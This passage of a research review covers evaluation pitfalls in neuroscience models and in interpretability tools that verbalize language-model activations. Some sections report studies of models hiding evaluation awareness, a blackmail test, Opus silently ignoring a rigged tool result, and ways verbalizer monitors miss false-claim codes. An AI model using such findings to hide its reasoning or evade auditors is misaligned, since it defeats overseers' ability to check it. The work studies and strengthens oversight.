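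This is only one dataset, and the number of trials needs careful tuning. The comparison would also miss any superfluous variable that models of the same design tend to share. Still, the result suggests that if researchers train an accurate model first and interpret it afterwards, some of what they find may have no counterpart in the brain.

Other studies with known answers also suggest that a model can predict well and still be wrong. Dabholkar and Barak cite work by Versteeg and colleagues in which several models predicted well but inferred different hidden variables. They also cite the reverse case, in which a model of a chaotic system inferred the hidden variables well but predicted badly. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* describes a similar check on models of human judgments about images. The researchers generated artificial judgments from each of 20 vision models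 in turn, fitted all the candidates to them, and tested whether the model that had produced the judgments fit best. It did not always do so.

### The same person in training and test

A hospital needs a diagnostic model to work on new patients. But EEG researchers often cut each recording into segments of a few seconds and split the segments at random between training and test data, so the same people appear in both. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this overlap in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*. They trained a network with a previously published design to distinguish recordings of 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease from those of 49 people with memory complaints but no diagnosed impairment.

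Five minutes of EEG gives 150 two-second segments. If a random tenth of them go into the test data, the network has already trained on about 135 segments from each person in the test. People's EEGs are distinctive, so the network can learn to recognise each person and associate them with their diagnosis. Brookshire and colleagues found that accuracy was 99.8% when segments were split at random, but 53.0%, about chance, when all of a person's segments went into either the training data or the test data.

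In the same comparison with a network that detects epileptic seizures, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. The drop was smaller because every patient had segments both with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient wasn't enough to tell whether a segment contained one. Of 63 published studies that used deep learning to identify disorders from EEG, only 17 clearly avoided this kind of leakage.

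Pretraining on thousands of hours of EEG doesn't solve the problem. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, tested REVE, a recent EEG foundation model, on three public datasets of people with and without schizophrenia. They trained a simple classifier on REVE's output, and decision trees on standard EEG measurements such as the strength of different frequencies.

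| Dataset | People | REVE, random segments | REVE, new people | Decision trees, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU | 84 | 96% | 83% | 82% |
| RepOD | 28 | 98% | 73% | 65% |
| SU-SZ | 77 | 89% | 59% | 65% |

Testing REVE on random segments instead of on new people raised its accuracy by an average of 22.5 percentage points. On new people, REVE beat the decision trees by a clear margin on only one dataset and lost to them on another. Its largest lead was on the dataset with only 28 people, so even that lead is uncertain.

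Information can also leak before training starts. Some researchers use the whole dataset to choose which EEG measurements best separate patients from healthy people, and only then set aside the test data. In Racz and Csukly's experiments, this added about 9 points to accuracy even when each person contributed just one data point. In the 95 papers they reviewed, the median best accuracy was 97% for evaluations with some form of leakage and 86% for those without.

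The remedy is to split the data by person before doing anything else. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* points out that better model design cannot correct a split that puts the same person in both the training and test sets. With foundation models, researchers also need to check whether the pretraining data includes recordings from the test set.

### Neighbouring moments in training and test

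Brain recordings drift slowly, so two measurements taken close together tend to be similar whatever the person is reading or hearing. If one goes into the training data and the other into the test data, a model can score well just by predicting similar activity for nearby moments.

This affected some of the best-known evidence that language models resemble the brain. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues used the activations of 43 language models to predict the brain activity of people reading or listening to the same text. GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, did best, and on one dataset it accounted for all the variation a model could be expected to explain. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, processes language by predicting what comes next. But they had split the data at random, so the training and test data could contain sentences from the same passage.

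In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a rival model that contains no information about language. It gives each sentence a list of numbers that depends only on when the sentence appeared. The second of four sentences in a passage might get (0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.1), with zeros in the positions for other passages. Neighbouring sentences in a passage therefore have similar lists, while the lists for sentences from different passages have no nonzero positions in common.

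With random splits, this model did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three of Schrimpf and colleagues' datasets. On the data from people reading passages, it accounted for more than 80% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, this model's score fell to zero, as its design guarantees. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above zero, so its activations carried some information about the brain's response to new text.

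The choice of split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL best matched the brain data. On the passage-reading data, early and late layers did best with random splits, while middle layers did best when whole passages were held out for testing. GPT-style models also no longer consistently outperformed language models that read text in both directions.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier version of the paper in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed with the criticism but worried that readers would extend it to the whole field. His spot-check suggested that most published studies hold out continuous stretches of data. He noted that the three datasets were small, and that larger studies had found a link between how well a model predicts words and how well it fits the brain. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that many studies avoid the error. Nastase suggests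 still harder tests, such as using new stories, words absent from the training data, or new people.

### Is a simpler model just as good?

Even with a clean split, a score means little without a good simple model for comparison. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) looked for the simplest features that could replace GPT2-XL on the passage-reading data. GPT2-XL's activations explained 3.4% of the variation in brain activity. Sentence length, the sentence's position in the passage and a fixed vector for each word together explained 3.2%. Adding two other, more complex features raised this to 3.5%, and adding GPT2-XL as well raised it to 3.8%, so GPT2-XL explained only a little that the other features did not.

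Sentence length and position also explain an earlier finding that GPT2-XL predicted brain activity surprisingly well even before training. Some researchers took this to mean that the transformer design is naturally brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues added up the activations of all the tokens in each sentence. An untrained network's activations have a slightly positive average, so longer sentences give larger totals. GPT2-XL also adds a different vector for each position in the text, which reveals where the sentence comes in the passage. Length and position explained essentially all the brain activity that the untrained network could.

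*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter controls, including random features that change as slowly as the real ones, to other recordings. None of the 146 candidate matches between language models and brains passed. But only 35 of the 414 comparisons of predictions had a positive raw score, so the controls had few positive scores to explain away, and the result is weak evidence about language models in general.

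In most comparisons, EEG foundation models outperform simpler models. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 30 foundation models against 25 models built for particular tasks, using 57 tasks from 23 datasets. They excluded results where a model's pretraining data overlapped with the test dataset. The foundation models did better on most tasks, and pretraining outperformed training the same network from scratch. More pretraining data improved results further, but larger models weren't consistently better, much as Han and colleagues found for electrodes inside the brain.

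*EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) carefully tuned both kinds of model and found a more mixed result. Leading foundation models performed better on two large clinical datasets, but a simple network called EEGNet beat them on a small dataset of imagined movements. Tuning often improved the simple models substantially, so a study that tunes only its own foundation model will exaggerate the benefit of pretraining.

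A pretrained model's lead over a specialised network can be small, even on large datasets. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (Dou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model pretrained on about 11,000 hours of clinical EEG. The model distinguished normal recordings from abnormal ones with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a specialised network trained from scratch.

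Chen, Peng and colleagues also found that the benefit of pretraining grew with the amount of labelled data available for the task. This fits the pattern in *EEG-FM-Audit*, but it is a problem for the field, because the shortage of labelled data was one of the main reasons to pretrain.

The results for fMRI are much worse. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of predicting people's scores on cognitive tests from their scans. The paper's simple method takes the correlation between the activity of every pair of brain regions, about 90,000 numbers for 424 regions, and fits a standard regression. On 955 people from the Human Connectome Project, its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the true scores. BrainLM, a foundation model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of fMRI recordings, reached 0.05 with 111 million parameters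 and 0.00 with 650 million. BrainMass, a model that takes the correlations between regions as its input, reached 0.45, but a regression on the same input reached 0.50.

Marraffini and colleagues blame BrainLM's training objective. Heartbeat, breathing and head movement cause much of the variation in fMRI, so a model that minimises squared error will learn these first. If they caused 95% of the variation, a model could reproduce their effects perfectly, ignore everything related to thought, and still have an FVE of 0.95. Similarly, the FVE of an NLA doesn't measure whether the missing part of an activation matters.

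Marraffini and colleagues compared BrainLM's reconstructions with the original recordings to find out what the model had lost. Correlations between pairs of regions partly survived, but patterns among three regions, measured by averaging the product zᵢ(t) · zⱼ(t) · zₖ(t) over time, were almost entirely gone. When they trained BrainLM further with a loss that preserves this structure, its predictions became as accurate as the simple regression's. That supports their diagnosis, but a model that only matches a regression on correlations is still hard to justify for this task.

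A score also needs a realistic upper limit. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose comparing a model's similarity to a brain with the similarity between two brains. If a model scores 0.63 after correction for noise, and another animal's brain would score 0.70, the model is 90% as good a match as a second animal. Feather and colleagues report that models have reached about this level on common tests of object recognition in monkeys, so further gains there may not distinguish good models from bad ones. In part of the monkey's frontal cortex, the best models are still far below it.

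### The right prediction for the wrong reason

Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. Mariya Toneva explains in The Transmitter that words with more letters usually have more sounds, so the model's information about letters helps it predict the cortex's response to sounds. Cleanly separating the training and test data doesn't solve this problem, because the correlation also holds in new text and new people.

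Toneva and her colleagues tested the explanation by finding where a language model represents word length and disrupting that information. The model could then no longer predict the auditory cortex. The simplest way to remove such information is to find a direction w in the activations, of length 1, that tracks the number of letters, and subtract each activation's component along it:

a′ = a − (a · w)w

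If removing the information along w makes predictions worse, they depended on that information. Disrupting a model can also do general damage, so researchers need to compare this result with the effect of removing something unrelated.

Another approach would be to choose words that break the correlation between the number of letters and the number of sounds. "Though" has six letters but only two sounds, while "cat" has three of each. A model that relies on spelling should predict a stronger response to "though" than to "cat", but the auditory cortex should not show one.

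Toneva says her team noticed the problem only because neuroscientists understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In less familiar parts of the brain, researchers may not think of the feature they need to remove. She also reports that further training on brain recordings leads language models to use features of speech beyond word length, although nobody has yet identified all of them.

### Laboratory methods that look like biology

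A model pretrained on data from many laboratories can also treat differences in method as differences between brains. The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together* gives an example from single-cell recordings. A small voltage arises where the fluid in the recording pipette meets the fluid around the cell. If researchers don't correct for it, their measurements are off by 10 to 15 millivolts. Laboratories follow different conventions and often don't report which one they used, so the same cell can appear to have two different voltages. The channels that make a neuron fire open within a narrow range of voltages, so a model built on the wrong values can mispredict how easily the cell fires.

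Many AI researchers expect a large enough model to learn to ignore such differences. The essay's author accepts that this can work if the data includes good records of the methods and the laboratories studied overlapping kinds of subject. Suppose one laboratory records only young mice and corrects the voltage, while another records only old mice and doesn't. No amount of data from these two laboratories can show whether a 12-millivolt difference comes from age or from the correction. Han and colleagues' comparison of pretraining on children and on adults has a similar weakness, because the adults' recordings also came from a different country.

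Good records of experimental methods can help recover much of what is lost. About a decade ago, Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues collected details of the methods behind thousands of published measurements and adjusted the measurements for differences in method. This raised the accuracy of matching new recordings to known neuron types from 48% to 81%.

The essay recommends shared file formats, standard experimental procedures, and a record of the conditions behind each measurement. Formats have improved a lot, but the other two are rare outside large collaborations. The author founded a company that develops a data-management platform and so has an interest in this conclusion, though the voltage example doesn't depend on it. A useful test for any brain foundation model would be to hold out all the data from one laboratory, as good EEG studies hold out all the data from some people.

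### Testing the model's own stimuli in the animal

The strongest check is to let the model design an experiment and then carry it out on a living brain. Neuroscientists call this an inception loop. Edgar Walker and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 for the primary visual cortex of mice:

1. They recorded neurons while a mouse looked at many images, and trained a model to predict the responses.
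2. They used the model to create an image that should excite a chosen neuron as much as possible.
3. They showed this image to the same mouse and recorded the same neuron again.

The second step starts from an arbitrary image x and repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that most increases the predicted response r(x):

x ← x + η · ∂r/∂x

Here η is a small step size, and a limit on contrast stops the image from simply becoming more intense. The resulting images excited the neurons more than control images did. Many contained complex shapes, which was surprising because neuroscientists had thought that neurons in this area responded most to simple striped patches.

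Leakage can't help a model pass this test, because the responses don't exist until after it has made its prediction. Shortcuts are also likely to fail. The procedure searches for whatever raises the predicted response, so if the model relies on a feature that accompanies the real cause in natural images, the search will tend to exaggerate that feature, and the neuron won't respond as predicted. Wang and colleagues used a milder test when they compared preferred orientations in the model and in live mice, since the experimenters chose the patterns themselves.

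Researchers can also use the method to choose between two models, A and B, that score equally well. They search for the image x that maximizes |r_A(x) − r_B(x)|, the difference between the models' predicted responses, show it to the animal, and keep the model that predicted the response better. But no image can separate two models that make the same prediction for every image, as can happen when they differ only in a superfluous hidden state. Researchers would then have to intervene in the brain, for example by silencing some neurons.

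De Schamphelaere and colleagues already run much the same loop on a language model when they test a MAEM's passages on the target model. Each round takes one run of the network, whereas a round with a mouse takes another recording session and depends on finding the same neurons again.

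## Are trained descriptions of activations true?

Nearly all measurements of confabulation concern claims about the text that the target model processed, because false claims about the text are easier to catch than false claims about the model's reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the most detailed of these measurements with their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims, sort them by specificity, and judge whether the text supported each one. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, such as the claim that it concerns the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. It supported only 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as exact quotations. Haiku sometimes misjudges a claim, but those errors can't explain such a large gap between themes and everything else.

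Most false claims were close to correct. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records referred to a particular set of royal annals that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, even though the activations rebuilt from the descriptions became more accurate.

### Good reconstructions from false statements

Before reinforcement learning, an NLA learns to imitate descriptions that Claude has guessed from the text. One group of researchers corrupted those guesses to test how much the finished NLA depends on them. They used Anthropic's published code with Qwen2.5-7B as the target and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the usual number. The control, an NLA trained on uncorrupted guesses, reached an FVE of 0.70.

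In the first test, Claude ended every guess by declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to do the same, but reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. In the second test, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording of its guesses, for example by comparing a list of retailers to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. The descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help identify the activation leave less room for words that do.

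In the third and most revealing test, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The NLA trained on such statements had an FVE of 0.33 after the warm start, compared with 0.61 for the control. By the end of reinforcement learning it had reached 0.68, almost the same as the control's 0.70.

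Reinforcement learning did not make the descriptions true. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that both NLAs made about 1,000 new passages, and was told to give partial credit generously. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, since a claim that is false of the text could conceivably still describe something in the activation. The share of plausible claims rose from 0.08% to 0.7% in the NLA that started from falsehoods, and fell from 21% to 7.6% in the control. Training therefore removed statements that were useless for reconstruction, but did little to remove false ones.

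The training objective explains why. Suppose a verbalizer describes each activation h with a text z, and the reconstructor turns z into R(z). Now let π be a rule that swaps every description for a different one, so that texts about dogs get the description for texts about cake and the other way round. A new reconstructor R′ can learn to undo the swap, so that R′(π(z)) = R(z), and then

‖h − R′(π(z))‖² = ‖h − R(z)‖²

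for every activation. The two NLAs have exactly the same loss, although one of them is always wrong. Only the warm start, and the penalty for moving away from it, tie the words to their ordinary meanings. If the warm start is false, the penalty helps to preserve the falsehoods. Co-smoothing has the same weakness in neuroscience, where models with different hidden states can make equally good predictions.

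The NLA trained on falsehoods was only partly a code of this kind. Even when told to write only false statements, Claude almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and the part of a description about the last token matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on that part of Claude's normal guesses reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims also tended to be related to the text. When a passage described an exercise routine, the NLA claimed it was about a book on rehabilitation exercise, which is wrong but still gives the reconstructor the right subject.

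Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. None of these changes lowered the FVE much, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording or order. But the changes preserve any false claims in the descriptions, so this test can't detect a code made of false claims.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and little data, and in practice nobody would deliberately start from false descriptions. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims with a lower FVE of 0.61, so its larger target or longer training may have helped. The control result is more worrying, because the standard recipe lost almost two thirds of its plausible claims during the stage that was supposed to improve it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not find this decline in Claude, and someone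 would have to repeat the experiment on a larger model to find out why.

### Vague and invented answers from oracles

The question put to an activation oracle can suggest a false answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers into oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. In one test about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle gave the confident answer that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable, which was unrelated to the case. The researchers found these made-up answers harder to recognise than an NLA's fabrications, because they seem to address the question.

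Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested the published Qwen3-8B oracle on safety tasks and found it hard to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that about half the oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. Others contained false information. Jakkli and colleagues also complained that an oracle can succeed by text inversion, which means inferring the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text.

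Bauer and colleagues built a benchmark, AObench, in response to these complaints. Its eleven tests include naming a secret word, detecting that a problem lacks necessary information, and predicting which answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. To expose text inversion, one test takes activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers change as they should.

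Bauer and colleagues' changes to training raised the average score on AObench from 0.244 to 0.435. The changes also made the answers more specific, raising the specificity score from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Hallucinations at first became more common, probably because an oracle that makes specific claims has more chances to be wrong, but later changes raised the score for avoiding them from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains as marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use. They also warn that the language models that grade the answers are unreliable on open-ended questions.

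Part of the problem was how researchers read the answers. Jakkli and colleagues found that the oracle was close to chance at detecting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Bauer and colleagues traced this largely to a tendency to answer "No" to everything. On one such test, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, but the relative probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated cases where the correct answer was "Yes" from those where it was "No" with an AUC of 0.83.

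### Does an oracle know when it is wrong?

An unreliable oracle would still be useful if it came with a trustworthy measure of confidence. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, Torrielli and colleagues sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

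Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. They tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 20 possible words and 6,000 trials for each method. The secret word never appears in the text, so an oracle that ignored the activations could be right at most 5% of the time.

Prompting the oracle to state its confidence did not work. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 21.7% of trials, so its calibration error was 1 − 0.217 = 0.783. The table compares this method with four others by AUC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

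| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Probability of choosing the label "very high" | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Scoring all 20 candidate words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

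The four oracles were also more accurate when given a list of candidates. They named the right word in 22% to 43% of trials when answering in free text, and in 53% to 65% when they had to choose from the list. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". On those trials, scoring the candidates found the right word between a third and half of the time. So some of the vagueness that Jakkli and colleagues complained about hides information that the oracle has.

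But an auditor who is looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of candidates. The best option is to ask repeatedly and keep only the answers that agree. In a version of the secret-word task where a single answer was right 47% of the time, Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed. That left 19% of the cases, and the agreed answer was right in 94% of them. Checking for agreement can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time. Such errors are rare in the secret-word task, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other or be obviously generic. But a wrong but natural guess about a model's motives might come up in all ten answers.

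### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

A verbalizer's answer may be correct but reveal nothing new about the target model. Suppose the target processes a sentence about France, and the verbalizer correctly answers that the currency is the euro. The target's activations may have encoded the euro, or the verbalizer may have recovered only the word "France" from them and supplied the currency from what it learned in training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tries to distinguish these cases. It defines privileged information as information that someone can get from a model's internals but not by prompting the model.

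They first tested verbalizers on six kinds of fact from earlier benchmarks, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For Llama-3.1-8B, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA averaged 64%, while Patchscopes, an older method that inserts an activation into a model without training, averaged 38%. But Llama also averaged 64% when they gave it only the original text and the question, with no activations. For Ministral-8B, text alone averaged 68% and the trained verbalizer 61%. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore no evidence that a verbalizer finds anything beyond the input.

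Next they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's layer 15 activations, and gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. The average over the six kinds of fact was again 64%. A verbalizer could therefore get its whole score by recovering the text, although this doesn't prove that it does.

To separate the two possibilities, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues taught the target model facts that the verbalizer could not know, such as the favourite foods and sports of invented people. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the person's name, and the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the stereotypes more often than the facts the target model had learned. In a third version, both the people and their attributes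 were made up, and neither method got a single attribute right. Later work on activation oracles also used facts about invented people as a test.

They then reversed the roles, training the verbalizer, but not the target, on facts about the fantasy people. A faithful verbalizer would have reported nothing about them, but this one answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, but guesses don't describe the target's activations either.

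The zero scores are harder to interpret, because a target may not retrieve such facts when it processes only a name. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a simple probe on activations from a similar target, and it was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the activations may have contained little information about these facts.

Newer verbalizers do better on tests of this kind. Activation oracles recovered some facts about fictional people, and on the secret-word task all four of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles scored far above the 5% possible without activations. So oracles extract some information that isn't in the text. It is unclear how much this contributes on ordinary tasks. Bauer and colleagues trained a model that received the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as their oracle, but they ran this comparison only once and don't consider it strong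 evidence. Even if the result holds up, an oracle could still show that a particular activation contains some piece of information, or how two models differ on the same text. But for monitoring what a model is doing, it would be no better than reading the transcript.

### A test for unspoken suspicion

Claims that a model privately suspects a test are among the most important verbalizers make and the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLA's claims indirectly, by steering Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was being evaluated. The share of transcripts in which the NLA detected this suspicion rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried, which is good evidence that the NLA responds to something relevant. But in a test of whether the model will blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it,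 partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model with a label they could check descriptions against. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. On questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, it used the symbol 99.7% of the time. When the system prompt stated that there was no evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in that test.

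Donnelly and colleagues then asked an activation oracle, trained on the original Qwen model, whether the modified model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. The oracle received an activation from before the symbol appeared. They tried 18 ways of asking and reading the answer, and the best predicted the symbol with a median AUC of 0.63 over four datasets. With the oracle's training switched off, the best of the 18 still reached 0.58, so the training added little. The oracle scored 0.72 on one dataset, but the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol in that dataset with an AUC of 0.97. Linear probes (best median AUC 0.66) and a method that translates activations into likely words (0.72) did not predict the symbol reliably either.

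Donnelly and colleagues didn't test an NLA, so their results don't settle whether NLAs can detect suspicion. The oracle also did best just before the model began its reasoning, when the model may not yet have reached a conclusion. The symbol mostly followed exam-like features of the prompt. It appeared less often where the original Qwen model had written that someone seemed to be testing its intentions, which is the suspicion that matters most for safety. Still, the task should have been fairly easy, because the cues were obvious and the model was about to state its verdict.

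### Checking a description by other means

The most convincing check of a description uses a method that doesn't rely on the verbalizer. During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had computed 491 before using the tool and then used its own result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the problem, and at the tool's reply it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92.

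The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Opus had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. This is reasonable, but the graphs confirmed only the account of the arithmetic. Independent checks also require much of the effort that an NLA is supposed to save, so they are practical only for a few important claims. And a handful of case studies can't show how often an NLA suggests a wrong explanation.

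Checking whether a claim is repeated takes much less work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. Neighbouring activations share a lot of information, so true claims can recur. But the same verbalizer describes all of them, so a systematic mistake can recur just as easily. The check is therefore best at filtering out random details.

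The reconstructor can also help a little in checking whether claims are true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did. But the effect varied so much between texts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it only a weak test of any single claim.

### Training for truth

One researcher trained an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B and found that the input text did not support about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's descriptions. Yet the reconstructor depended heavily on these details. Swapping them for others of the same kind, such as one company's name for another's, lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the topic and style lowered it by only 0.07. This is as expected if false details serve as a code. If reconstruction alone doesn't reward truth, developers can add something that does.

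The researcher then added a second reward, equal to the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the source text. After 800 more training steps, the average share on unseen text had risen from 0.12 to 0.42, and the FVE from 0.413 to 0.419. So for this model, more accurate details did not worsen the reconstruction. But the reward counts only exact matches, so a verbalizer can raise its score by copying words from the input or by mentioning fewer specifics.

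*Faithful Activation Verbalization* goes further and trains its verbalizer, called an inverter, solely to recover the original text from the last token's activation. A separate language model then answers questions using only the inverter's output, so a reader can see whether an error came from the inverter or from the answering model. After ordinary training, the inverter writes eight versions of the text for each activation. Further training makes it more likely to write versions that preserve the gist, the details, and the proper nouns and numbers.

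For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version answered 62.5% of questions about the gist and 62.3% of questions about details. The best earlier method reached 45.4% and 53.1%. The same language model graded the answers in training and in this test, which may have inflated the scores. The training also caused repetition. In more than a third of the new inverter's outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

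Summaries of patients' medical notes, which the inverter had not trained on, were a harder test. Earlier verbalizers invented a name for the patient in 87% to 99% of cases, while the inverter did so in 10%. However, the inverter gave the correct name only 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided false names by giving none. Preference training doesn't explain the improvement, because the rate of invented names was even lower before it, at 6%. Preference training also reduced accuracy about the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, no better than a model could do without any information about the patient. Omitting a name is much better than inventing one, but these results come more from the form of the task than from rewards for faithfulness.

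A third approach is to train the verbalizer to write text that anyone can check by running the target model, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues did with their MAEM. This check depends less on judgement than the others here, though the reader still has to interpret the passage.

All of these methods reward or check agreement with a text or an activation. None rewards true statements about what the target model plans or suspects, because no one can supply the correct answers in ordinary training. So far, we can only hope that a verbalizer that learns to describe texts accurately will also become more accurate about the model's reasoning.

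### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the data with methods that were common at the time. They found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of p < 0.05, a single test on pure noise has a 5% chance of giving a false positive, but 20 independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of giving at least one.

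*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Its example is BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, many of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Other researchers had already found that SAEs produce apparently meaningful features from random transformers and that circuit searches find explanations in random networks.

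Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations but not every misleading result. A random network still passes along information about its input words, which a probe can use to predict sentiment accurately. That accuracy isn't evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. Suppose a probe is tested on B of them, and m score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is then

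p = (m + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even that few can be enough to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Researchers can also randomise a single layer, shuffle the labels, or compare the network with a partly trained version of itself, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out. In the paper's tests of probes, such comparisons eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

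The paper does not apply its tests to verbalizers, and doing so would take some care. A verbalizer trained on normal activations might write nonsense about a randomised network simply because it was not trained on activations like these. A fair comparison would therefore require a new verbalizer for each randomised network. Training 20 oracles for a model like Qwen3-8B would take only 200 GPU-hours, but 20 NLAs for Gemma-3-27B would take more than 11,000. Another test, which takes much less compute, is to give an existing verbalizer activations from a different text. If a claim about the model's motives appears just as often after the swap, it probably comes from the verbalizer.

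Several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. The paper considers this the deeper problem, and randomisation can't solve it. The two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, which had almost the same FVE, are an example, and both would presumably do far better than chance. The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, or design interventions that can decide between them. For NLAs, this could mean training several from different warm starts and trusting only the claims they share.

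The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements because that work is meant to suggest hypotheses, not to test them. Much of what auditors do with NLAs is exploratory, but they also measure how often a model suspects it is being tested, and the exemption doesn't cover that. A transcript counts as showing suspicion if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions an evaluation. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning one by mistake, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would be counted wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the kind of comparison the paper asks for on 50 ordinary coding transcripts. Two counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In ten of their 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

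## What does mechanistic analysis offer when the whole network is open to inspection?

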